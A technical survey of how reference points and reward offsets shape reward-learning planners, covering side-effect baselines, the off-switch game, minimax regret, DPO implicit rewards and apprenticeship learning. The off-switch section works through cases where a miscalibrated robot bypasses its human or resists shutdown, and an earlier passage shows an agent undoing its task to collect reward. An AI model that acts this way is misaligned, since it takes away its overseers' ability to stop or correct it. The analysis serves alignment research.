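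A worst-case planner with the initial state at zero can do the same. Suppose one candidate reward function gives −1 to the customer eating the sushi and another gives +1. Letting the customer eat then has a lowest value of −1, while removing the dish keeps the value at 0, so the planner removes it. If zero is instead what happens when the robot does nothing, the customer's meal is worth 0 and removing the dish has a lowest value of −1, so the planner leaves it alone. The initial state and a default action are different reference points whenever the world changes by itself. They are the same in the delivery robot's depot because nothing happens there.

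If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, it prevents interference but can cause offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A worst-case planner that uses the same baseline only to set its zero would put the vase back only if some candidate reward function scored a broken vase higher than an intact one.

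Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best. In the sushi world, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The researchers built these worlds to expose the failures, so the scores don't show how common the failures are. But they also picked the best of eight values of β for each penalty, and none of the eight prevented the failures caused by a bad baseline.

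In 2018 they preferred to compare the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Each change then incurs a penalty only once, which removes the reason to undo it. This baseline moves with the agent, like the zero of the replanning robot, and it has a related weakness. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper therefore recommends doing nothing from the start as the baseline after all.

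Lindner and colleagues reply that this brings back the bad kind of offsetting along with the good. A designer could reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. They object that a reward large enough to deter this may also lead the agent to ignore other damage, that many tasks have no single finished state, and that an agent that earns reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field still needs a new baseline.

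The two groups also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, it represents what happens by default, good or bad, and is used to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. A worst-case planner needs a safe baseline because it falls back on its baseline when the candidates conflict.

### The off switch

Switching the robot off is another possible default. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, which is worth Uₐ to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 by definition. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

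A rational person allows the action if Uₐ is at least 0. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Uₐ being 5 or −3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2.5, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot also assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of Uₐ.

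"The Off-Switch Game" sets the value of being switched off to zero "without loss of generality", which is correct as long as Uₐ means how much better the action is than being switched off. Adding 10 to the value of every outcome, including the switched-off one, doesn't change that difference. The outcome set to zero can also be harmful. If switching off a moving car makes it crash, Uₐ is how much better the action is than a crash.

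But we can't learn Uₐ in this sense from comparisons among actions, just as we couldn't tell from comparisons between trips whether the taxi driver should go home. Rewards of 3 and 1 for two actions fit a person's answers exactly as well as −1 and −3, but the first pair means both actions are better than switching the robot off, and the second means both are worse.

If the robot combines such a reward with an off switch worth 0, an offset can therefore determine what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. In the table, this person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Uₐ/2)), and the offset is added to the robot's estimate of Uₐ but not to the value of being switched off.

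| Offset | Possible Uₐ | Act at once | Wait | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or −3 | 1 | 2.04 | 0 |
| +10 | 15 or 7 | 11 | 10.89 | 0 |
| −10 | −5 or −13 | −9 | −0.20 | 0 |

Without an offset, the robot waits. With an offset of +10, it bypasses the person, because it is sure the action is good and expects the person to sometimes stop it by mistake. With −10, it switches itself off. Every comparison between actions would have the same probability in all three rows.

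Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about Uₐ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = σ² E[π′(Uₐ)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. An offset changes μ but not σ. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. A robot that is too certain and knows that the person is irrational has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. A large offset can upset this balance even if the robot has the right amount of uncertainty about how actions compare.

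One remedy is to treat the offset as uncertain. If the robot considers all three offsets in the table equally likely, waiting is worth 4.24 on average and acting at once is worth only 1, so it waits. The person then chooses between allowing the action and switching the robot off, which provides the missing evidence about the offset. If the person presses the switch, the probability of the +10 offset falls from one third to about 0.01.

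## Subtracting the maximum-entropy normaliser

A default such as staying put is only as good as the outcome it leads to, and somebody has to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also propose a reference point that needs no default, because it compares each trajectory with everything else the robot could do. For each candidate wᵢ, the planner subtracts log Z(wᵢ), the normaliser of the maximum-entropy model. That model gives a trajectory the probability exp(w·φ)/Z, so the new score is

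wᵢ·φ(ξ) − log Z(wᵢ) = log P(ξ | wᵢ)

This is the logarithm of the probability that a noisy demonstrator with that reward would take the trajectory.

The delivery robot values only charge under candidate A and only parcels under candidate B. Under A, Z is e⁴ + e² + e⁰ ≈ 63, and its logarithm is 4.14. Under B, Z is e⁰ + e² + e⁷ ≈ 1,105, and its logarithm is 7.01.

| Option | Score under A | Score under B | Lowest score |
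|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −0.14 | −7.01 | −7.01 |
| Road | −2.14 | −5.01 | −5.01 |
| Shortcut | −4.14 | −0.01 | −4.14 |

The robot takes the shortcut. A demonstrator who cared only about charge would take the shortcut 1.6 per cent of the time. One who cared only about parcels would take the road 0.7 per cent of the time and stay 0.09 per cent of the time. The planner finds each option's lowest probability across the two demonstrators and picks the option for which it is highest.

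Shifting the features does not change this score, so the robot takes the shortcut under all three encodings, whereas before it went to a different place under each.

### What the normaliser controls for

The highest possible reward is 4 under candidate A and 7 under candidate B. Without a correction, an option worth 0 under both looks equally good under each, even though it falls 4 short of the maximum under A and 7 short under B. Subtracting log Z removes the difference in available reward, so the result measures how well an option does by each candidate's own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely describe this as controlling for the total amount of reward available.

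They also describe the reference point as "the expected reward across any trajectory", which is misleading. The plain average over the three options is 2 under A and 3 under B. If the planner subtracted those averages, the lowest scores would be −3 for staying, −1 for the road and −2 for the shortcut, and the robot would take the road.

The normaliser is a soft maximum. With N trajectories, it lies between the best return and the best return plus log N. It also equals the maximum-entropy demonstrator's average return plus the entropy of its choices. Under A, the average return is 3.70 and the entropy is 0.44. Under B, they are 6.96 and 0.05.

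The entropy term makes the result depend on how finely the engineer divides up the options. Suppose the depot has several parking bays and the map records which one the robot waits in. Staying then counts as several trajectories with identical features, and each extra one adds e⁴ to Z under A but only 1 under B. With three bays, log Z under A rises to 5.15 and the robot takes the road. With 173 bays, it stays at the depot. The robot's prospects are the same in each case, so subtracting the normaliser has replaced a dependence on how engineers encode features with a dependence on how they count trajectories.

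### From the normaliser to regret

A temperature τ controls how much the lesser options contribute to the soft maximum. The reference point becomes

τ log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)/τ)

and τ = 1 gives log Z. As τ falls towards zero, the largest term dominates the sum and the expression approaches the best achievable return, 4 under A and 7 under B. An option's score is then minus its regret under that candidate. Maximising the lowest score becomes minimising the largest regret.

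At high temperatures, all trajectories count almost equally, and the reference point approaches the plain average plus τ log N. Above a temperature of about 3.1, the robot switches to the road, which it also chose with the averages.

Dividing every weight by five has the same effect on the choice as raising the temperature from 1 to 5, so it also makes the robot take the road. This is a problem because behaviour alone doesn't determine the scale of the weights. Minimax regret avoids it, since multiplying all weights by a common factor multiplies all regrets by that factor. But the choice still depends on the relative scale of the candidates. Doubling only A's weights makes the largest regrets 7 for staying, 5 for the road and 8 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the road.

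### Savage's rule and the added option

Minimax regret is much older than reward learning. Leonard Savage described it in 1951 as a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, though he did not endorse it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009). Abraham Wald had proposed the worst-case rule a year earlier. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied such rules using axioms, which are conditions a reasonable rule might satisfy.

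Such problems are usually written as a table, with the options as rows and the possible states of the world as columns. Here, the columns are candidate rewards. One of Milnor's axioms, column linearity, requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column leave the ranking of the options unchanged. Shifting the features creates this kind of offset. The worst-case rule violates the axiom, but minimax regret satisfies it because regret is measured from the best entry in the column, which shifts by the same constant.

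Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, find little intuitive appeal in column linearity and replace it with an independence axiom about risks that the decision-maker can't influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the delivery robot carries out its plan or runs a fixed errand worth 0 under A and 4 under B. The expected values are then (2, 2) for staying, (1, 3) for the road and (0, 5.5) for the shortcut.

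The worst-case planner now plans to stay. If the errand falls through, it takes the road instead, although the errand was never part of its choice. The errand only halves every regret, so a planner that minimises regret chooses the shortcut both before and after the toss.

The drawback of regret is that it depends on which options exist. Suppose the robot could also spend the day on a charger that blocks the loading bay, and doing so is worth 8 under A and −5 under B.

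| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret | Largest regret once the charger exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Road | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Charger | – | – | – | 12 |

The robot never chooses the charger because it has the largest regret. But adding the charger raises the best return under A from 4 to 8, which increases the shortcut's regret, so the robot takes the road instead. Subtracting log Z causes the same switch. The normaliser under A rises from 4.14 to 8.02, and the lowest scores become −7.01 for staying, −6.02 for the road, −8.02 for the shortcut and −12.01 for the charger. A worst-case planner with a fixed reference point, such as the depot, doesn't change its choice when the charger is added.

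The charger affects regret because it is the only option worth 8 under A. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker axiom, under which a new option can't affect the ranking of the old ones unless it is uniquely best in some column. The normaliser violates even this axiom at τ = 1, because the extra parking bays changed the robot's choice although they were never uniquely best.

Puppe and Schlag's main result implies that no rule can ignore both offsets and added options while satisfying their other axioms. They prove that, when the ranges of values in different columns overlap, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies those axioms, independence and a weaker condition on added options. A rule that ignored both offsets and added options would therefore have to be minimax regret, but the charger shows that minimax regret responds to added options.

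Each of the other reference rules violates one of the requirements. Fixing the depot at zero treats one option differently from the rest, which violates the requirement that the labels of options not matter. Expected reward with equal weights violates the requirement that listing a column twice change nothing. For a list of posterior samples, this second violation is desirable, because a reward that appears twice as often should count for more.

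Puppe and Schlag discuss a "joy" criterion, which instead compares each option with the worst one in the same column. Offsets cancel here too, but the choice depends on which bad options are available. The delivery robot takes the road at first, since the worst return is 0 under both candidates. Once the charger lowers the worst return under B to −5, every option's score under B rises by 5, and the robot stays at the depot.

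The overlap condition is a problem for learned rewards. Puppe and Schlag motivate it with a firm whose profits are always lower in a recession than in a boom. If the ranges don't overlap, a rule that ignores the recession satisfies the same axioms as the worst-case rule. The candidates' values overlap, since they run from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 7, but adding 10 to every value under B would separate them without changing anything a demonstrator does. The axiomatic case for planning against the worst candidate therefore depends on somebody having already aligned the candidates' zeros. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret also needs comparable values, even though it uses only differences within each column.

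### Regret when the reward is uncertain

Regan and Boutilier apply Savage's rule directly to Markov decision processes with a partly known reward. They describe the uncertainty by a set of possible rewards, for example an upper and a lower bound for each action in each state, and a policy by its visitation frequencies, which are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return is the product of frequencies f and rewards r, and the problem is

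min over f of max over r, g of (r·g − r·f)

Here g is a rival policy. An imagined adversary picks the reward and the rival that make f look worst.

If the largest regret of f is δ, no policy would have done better than f by more than δ, whatever the true reward. The worst return does not provide this guarantee. For the delivery robot, δ is 4 if it must commit to one option. If it can randomise, it can stay with probability 4/11 and take the shortcut with probability 7/11, which lowers δ to about 2.55. Regan and Boutilier argue that the worst-case rule leads to conservative policies, whereas regret penalises a policy under some reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward.

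Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the user. They ask whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least b, focusing on uncertain rewards that matter to the current policy or to the adversary's rival policy. The threshold b is meaningful only on a scale with a known zero and unit. They note that an interviewer can instead ask the user to compare an outcome with a gamble. If the gamble is between two fixed outcomes, those outcomes fix the scale's zero and unit.

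The less conservative attitude is dangerous for Alice's robot. Suppose it can reach the target over three grass cells or over two dirt cells and one lava cell. With the usual weights, the grass route has a return of 0.4. The lava route has a return of −8.8 if lava is worth −10 and 11.2 if it is worth +10.

| Route | Lowest return | Regret if lava is −10 | Regret if lava is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
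| Grass | 0.4 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Lava | −8.8 | 9.2 | 0 |

The worst-case planner stays on the grass, but the planner that minimises regret and the one that subtracts log Z both drive through the lava. With two options and two candidates, minimax regret always chooses the same option as averaging the two candidates with equal weight, which is the rule that worst-case planning was meant to replace.

More candidate reward functions don't necessarily help, because only the largest regret counts. If 99 samples assign lava a reward of −10 and one assigns it +10, the robot still drives in. A single optimistic sample may be enough to send a regret planner into unfamiliar terrain, whereas a worst-case planner avoids it if even one sample is pessimistic. The regret guarantee holds, but it treats a missed gain as seriously as an equally large loss.

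### When the adversary chooses the maze

Minimax regret has more convincing support in a related problem, where the reward is known and the environment varies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one of its gridworlds, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, a mouse that runs to that corner scores almost perfectly, but it fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

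Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can be close to optimal on average and still do this if the revealing mazes are rare enough. They also prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any mix of mazes. The proof relies on the mouse seeing which maze it is in, because then some policy is optimal in every maze and has zero regret. The delivery robot can't see whether A or B is right, so its largest regret is well above zero under any policy.

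In training, an adversary repeatedly selects the mazes in which the mouse's estimated regret is highest. When the training mazes were chosen at random, the mouse pursued the cheese only if the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of them. With each of the regret-based methods, 1 per cent was enough. The most flexible adversary, given the exact best possible return for every maze, kept the agent pursuing the right goal in all three test environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the wrong one.

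Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had the adversary select mazes with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In about 80 per cent of the mazes it collected, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary mazes. The mouse could earn nothing in these mazes, and it failed to learn even the ordinary ones. An unsolvable maze gives every policy a low return, much as a candidate reward with a large negative offset does. Subtracting the best achievable return gives such a maze a regret of zero, so selecting for high regret avoids it.

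Computing regret still requires knowing the best achievable return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the highest return the agent had obtained in a level, the flexible adversary did worse than random selection in a task with keys and chests. The agent rarely obtained a high return in the revealing levels, so their estimated regret was small. The theory also assumes that the reward signal is reliable in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases, so their method can complement uncertainty about the reward but can't replace it.

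### Computing the normaliser and dividing it among steps

A robot with four moves and 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves. Summing over them one by one is hopeless, but on a known map with certain movements a program can work backwards from the last step:

V(s) = r(s) + log Σₐ exp(V(s′))

Here V(s) is the logarithm of the sum over all continuations from state s, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. At the start state, V is log Z. The program has to repeat this calculation for every candidate and every new map, and the state space must be small enough to work through.

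Minimax regret is harder to compute exactly. Regan and Boutilier's method solves a series of optimisation problems, and the adversary's part of each problem has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. They found that the series converges quickly but that each round can take a lot of computation. They also tried allowing fractional values for these variables, which worked well in practice but gives only a lower bound on the regret.

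Regan and Boutilier later sped up the calculation in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* by using only policies that are optimal for some possible reward. But their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* reports that there are usually so many of these policies that the advantage largely disappears. They therefore keep a limited set of them and revise it while questioning the user.

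Random dynamics cause a different problem, because the robot chooses its actions but chance determines part of the trajectory. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 1. The best expected return is 1. A sum over trajectories treats the return of 10 as if the robot could choose it, so log Z is about 10. Weighting each outcome by its probability lowers this to 5.41, which is still far above the best expected return. A better calculation averages over chance first and takes the soft maximum only over actions, which gives 1.34. Regan and Boutilier avoid the problem by comparing the expected returns of whole policies.

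The per-step planner also needs a share of log Z for each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the rewards along a trajectory sum to its log probability, so the shares must add up to log Z, but they give no rule for dividing it.

Splitting log Z equally across the day, the obvious choice, can make the robot's decision depend on when the parcels come in. Suppose the delivery robot's day has two halves, and the remaining charge counts only in the evening. The road yields one parcel in each half. The shortcut yields nothing in the morning, while the robot climbs the hill, and seven parcels in the afternoon. Half of log Z is 2.07 under A and 3.50 under B. Each half is scored by the lower of its values under A and B, so the shortcut scores −3.50 in the morning (from B) and −2.07 in the afternoon (from A), for a total of −5.58. The road scores −5.01, so the robot takes the road. If the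 seven parcels came in evenly over the day, the shortcut would score −4.14 and win.

Each step can instead be scored by the log probability of the action taken there. When movements are certain, these scores add up to the trajectory's log probability under each candidate. The robot makes its only decision in the morning, so that step gets the whole score, and the robot takes the shortcut whenever the parcels arrive. Dividing the score this way is a form of potential shaping. But each step's score now depends on what the robot could do later, so the planner can no longer assign one fixed number to a cell of lava or grass.

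### The implicit reward of Direct Preference Optimization

Language-model training has a widely used method in which the normaliser sets the zero without anyone having to compute it. The starting point is an objective that rewards good responses and penalises departures from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree. The constant β, which earlier measured a demonstrator's reliability, here plays the part of the temperature. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that maximises the objective:

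π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses to the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

There are too many possible responses to compute Z(x) directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) avoids this computation by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula. The only probabilities left in the formula are ones that the policy and the reference model can compute. The method adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the human comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

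The trained policy π still defines a reward, called the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

For the optimal policy, the implicit reward r̂ is the original reward minus β log Z(x). Among the equivalent rewards, which differ only by an offset per prompt, it is the one whose own normaliser, β log Z(x), is zero. With r̂ in the formula for Z, each term π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂/β) equals π(y|x). These probabilities add up to one over all responses, so Z is one and its logarithm is zero. Adding a nonzero constant c to r̂ would change β log Z to c, so no other equivalent reward has a normaliser of zero.

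Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 3 and 1 as before, and β is 1. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, log Z is 2.43 and the implicit rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same implicit rewards. If the reference policy instead gives the better response a probability of 0.9, the implicit rewards are 0.09 and −1.91. The difference is 2 in every case, but the zero point depends on the reference policy. An implicit reward of zero means only that training did not change the response's probability.

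This fixes the offset, as subtracting log Z did for the delivery robot. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that a version of the method that takes its comparisons from a trained reward model gives the same result for any two equivalent rewards. However, the zero carries no information about people's preferences. It follows from probabilities adding up to one, so it would hold even for an untrained or badly trained policy. One question Rafailov and colleagues left open is how well such a policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward function.

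The reference policy also limits how high an implicit reward can go. No response can have a probability above one, so r̂ is at most −β log π_ref(y|x). With β = 1, a response that the reference model gives 90 per cent of the time can score at most 0.11, while one that it gives once in a thousand times can score up to 6.91. A high implicit reward therefore shows that training made a response much more likely, and an excellent answer that the model would have given anyway scores close to zero.

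## Measuring reward against the training data or the demonstrator

The remaining proposal of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is to measure reward against what the robot did in training. Inferring the reward from Alice's proxy already requires φ̃, the robot's average feature counts in training, and the planner can subtract them from the features of every option:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·(φ(ξ) − φ̃)

Suppose the delivery robot always took the road in training, so that φ̃ is (2, 2). The road then has a value of 0 under both candidates. Staying is 2 better than the road under A and 2 worse under B. The shortcut is 2 worse under A and 5 better under B. The lowest value is −2 for both staying and the shortcut and 0 for the road, so the robot takes the road. As with the initial state, re-encoding the features doesn't change the choice.

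Setting the reward of the training counts to zero, rather than that of the initial state, makes a robot in doubt repeat what it did in training instead of standing still. It departs from that behaviour only for something better under every candidate reward function. This suits a robot whose owner wants parcels delivered. Nobody has to judge which default is safe, because Alice has already watched the robot behave this way and left her proxy unchanged.

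### The comparison in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the three reference points in Lavaland, a gridworld version of Alice's problem. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, apart from the target. The test maps also contain lava, which Alice didn't foresee. In one version, the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the other, two sensors report the terrain separately and always agree in training, but on a lava cell one reads grass and the other reads the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran every combination of reference point and minimum (per step or over the whole trajectory) on both versions.

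The training feature counts did best. The choice between the two kinds of minimum mattered more, and the per-step minimum did better. Both results appear as bar charts, and the text doesn't give the size of either advantage.

An example with two candidate rewards suggests how the two results are connected. Every training route ended at the target, so Alice's proxy doesn't determine whether the target is worth 1 or 50. One candidate gives the target 1 and lava +10, and the other gives the target 50 and lava −10. Both give dirt 0.1. The robot can reach the target over four dirt cells, as it did in training, or over three dirt cells and one lava cell. Measured from the start, each route's value is its total reward minus the reward for standing on the starting dirt for all five steps.

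| Route | Zero point | Target 1, lava +10 | Target 50, lava −10 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Start | 0.9 | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| Lava | Start | 10.8 | 39.8 | 10.8 |
| Dirt | Training route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava | Training route | 9.9 | −10.1 | −10.1 |

If the start is set to zero, the robot drives through the lava. The candidate reward function that penalizes lava gives the target such a high reward that its score is never the minimum, so its lava penalty doesn't affect the robot's choice. If the training route is set to zero instead, the reward for reaching the target cancels because it is the same for both routes, and the comparison depends only on the lava.

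The per-step planner avoids the lava even with the start at zero, because it scores the lava cell on its own, at −10.1. A third sample that gave the target 1 and lava −10 would also have kept the trajectory-wide planner out of the lava. This fits the suspicion of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that the trajectory-wide planner does poorly because it has too few samples.

They think the training counts succeeded because the test maps resembled the training maps. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, which is the training mix with one cell in twenty turned into lava. The robot could usually find a route much like one it could have taken in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

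The delivery robot shows what can happen when the situations differ. Suppose it trained in another town and now has to choose among the same three options as before:

| Training average (charge, parcels) | Stay | Road | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town (2, 2) | −2 | 0 | −2 | Road |
| Quiet town (4, 1) | −1 | −2 | −4 | Stay |
| Busy town (1, 6) | −6 | −4 | −1 | Shortcut |

The candidates, the hill and the parcels are the same in every row. After training in the quiet or the busy town, the robot can't reproduce its old results, so it has no familiar option to fall back on and every option's lowest value is negative. It picks the option whose lowest value is closest to zero, and the robot trained in the busy town drives over a steep hill it has never seen.

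A difference in run length has a similar effect. If test runs last twice as long as training runs, the total counts from training offset only half of those from a comparable test run. Using an average per step avoids this. The paper describes its reference point in two ways, as the expected features of a robot following the proxy and as an average feature value in the training environment. These aren't quite the same, since a robot that avoids grass encounters less of it than the map contains.

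Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran this comparison to pick a planner for their main experiment, which compares ways of learning the reward and doesn't vary the reference point. The main experiment includes a harder version of Lavaland, where the robot observes 50 numbers per cell instead of terrain features. The numbers are drawn at random around an average that depends on the terrain, and they have no meaningful zero. An average over many training cells should be a steadier reference than the noisy reading from a single starting cell, but the comparison of reference points covered only the two simpler versions.

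### Apprenticeship learning as a game

The idea of measuring a policy against a demonstrator is older than inverse reward design. In apprenticeship learning, a program observes an expert and looks for a policy that does about as well, without knowing the reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) traces the formal problem to Abbeel and Ng, who asked for a policy that visits states about as often as the expert does. It also shows that this problem is a game. For linear rewards, we can write the game as

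max over π of min over w of w·(μ_π − μ_E)

where μ_π and μ_E are the average feature counts of the learner and the expert. One player picks the policy π. The other picks the weights w that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert. This is worst-case planning with the expert at zero.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proposed an algorithm for this game in 2007, ten years before inverse reward design. In each of many rounds, the policy player chooses the best policy for the current weights, and the other player then uses multiplication to increase the weights on whatever that policy neglected.

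Suppose the expert is a driver who always takes the road, and the weights start evenly split between charge and parcels. The best reply is the shortcut, which falls 2 behind the driver on charge, so the weight on charge grows. Once it exceeds 7/11, the best reply is to stay, which falls behind on parcels, so the weight shifts back toward parcels. Over many rounds, the robot stays 7/11 of the time and takes the shortcut 4/11 of the time, which is the same lottery that a randomising worst-case planner prefers to the road. This lottery beats the driver by 0.55 under both candidates. The robot never takes the road, although the road is the reference point and the robot would choose it if it had to commit to a single option.

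The advantage of the expert's behaviour over other reference points is that, if the learner can copy the expert, the best policy does at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward. This includes the true reward if it is among the candidates. Copying the expert always gives a lowest value of 0, so the best policy's lowest value is at least 0. If the initial state's reward is set to zero instead, the guarantee is only that the robot does at least as well as it would by standing still.

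In practice, the learner sees only some of the expert's behaviour and has to find its policy by trial and error. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) proves a bound on the gap between the learner and the expert across all possible costs. The bound is the sum of the policy player's regret, the cost player's regret, and a statistical error due to the finite number of demonstrations. More rounds of play can reduce the two regret terms but not the statistical error.

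Syed, Bowling and Schapire replaced the rounds with a single linear program in 2008. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to this method as a way to solve their trajectory-wide problem. Brown and colleagues call it LPAL and list three limitations. The engineer must know whether each feature is good or bad. The method needs very accurate estimates of the expert's feature counts, and so a great many demonstrations. Its adversary may use any weights in the allowed set, even ones that contradict the demonstrations.

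The assumption about good and bad features matters more than it may seem. For their own experiments, Brown and colleagues removed it and let the adversary choose any weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. The lowest value is then

−maxⱼ |μ_π,j − μ_E,j|

where j runs over the features. Any difference from the expert now counts against the learner, because some allowed reward function dislikes it. The best possible value is 0, and the learner gets it only by matching the expert's feature counts exactly. The delivery robot would go back to the road, since extra charge or extra parcels might be bad. An adversary with this much freedom turns the method into pure imitation.

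### One demonstration, two objectives

Brown and colleagues limit the adversary by drawing the candidates from a posterior. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning or BROIL, maximises

λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ψ]

Here ψ is the policy's performance under a randomly drawn candidate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the average. The engineer can define ψ as the policy's return or as that return minus the demonstrator's. With linear rewards, the subtraction requires only the demonstrator's feature counts, multiplied by each candidate's weights.

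The reference point affects only the CVaR term, because offsets don't change which policy has the highest average. The two objectives therefore give the same policy at λ = 1.

These two objectives were tested in the gridworld where the most cautious robot crossed red only when it used raw returns. The exit is in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration shows that the demonstrator prefers white to red and wants to leave, but it doesn't cover the states in the top right, from which the shortest way out crosses red. Red is worse than white under all 2,000 candidates, but by different amounts.

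Two of the possible candidates are enough to show why the objectives disagree. One gives white −0.6 and red −0.8, and the other gives white 0 and red −1. (Both sets of weights have length 1, as Brown and colleagues require.) Suppose the shortcut crosses one white cell and one red, the detour crosses four white cells, and so did the demonstrator. Leaving out discounting, the returns are:

| Route | White −0.6, red −0.8 | White 0, red −1 | Lowest return | Lowest, relative to demonstrator |
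|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −1.4 | −1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| Detour | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |

With raw returns, the worst case is that every cell has a negative reward, and the best response is to leave quickly, through red cells if necessary. That case is harmless when returns are measured relative to the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator also incurred the penalty for white cells. The remaining danger is that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the robot takes the detour. Brown and colleagues give the same explanation for their result.

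Both policies have some justification. If every step really is costly, the shortcut is right, and the relative planner gives up a gain of 1 to avoid an equally large loss. But the raw planner is cautious about a cost it can do little about, while the relative planner is cautious about what the demonstrator avoided.

The length of the demonstration also matters. If the demonstrator had started near the exit and crossed only two white cells, the lowest relative value would be −1 for the shortcut and −1.2 for the detour, and the robot would go through red. The demonstrator would still prefer white to red by the same amount, but its return would be a worse match for a trip from the top right. A reference point works best when the demonstration starts from the same position as the robot.

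Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with their version of LPAL and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. LPAL avoided red, but its objective of matching the demonstrator's feature counts exactly made its policy highly random and sometimes slow to leave. The maximum-entropy policy was also random and sometimes crossed red. Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior than either method.

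That comparison is limited evidence because it covers one small gridworld designed to make the difference visible, and it measures the policies against the posterior samples that BROIL optimises for. The method is practical to compute, though. The linear program for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

### Learning the policy by gradient steps

Instead of solving a linear program, Javed and colleagues improve a policy by trial. In each round, their program runs the current policy, computes the return of those runs under every candidate, finds the candidates that make up the worst cases, and changes the policy to do better under them. For the relative objective, the CVaR part of the change is

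(1/(1 − α)) Σ pᵢ 1[vᵢ(π) − vᵢ(E) ≤ σ*] ∇vᵢ(π)

Here vᵢ(π) and vᵢ(E) are the returns of the policy and the demonstrator under candidate i, pᵢ is the candidate's probability, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. The bracket is 1 for the worst candidates, those at or below the cut-off σ*, and 0 for the rest.

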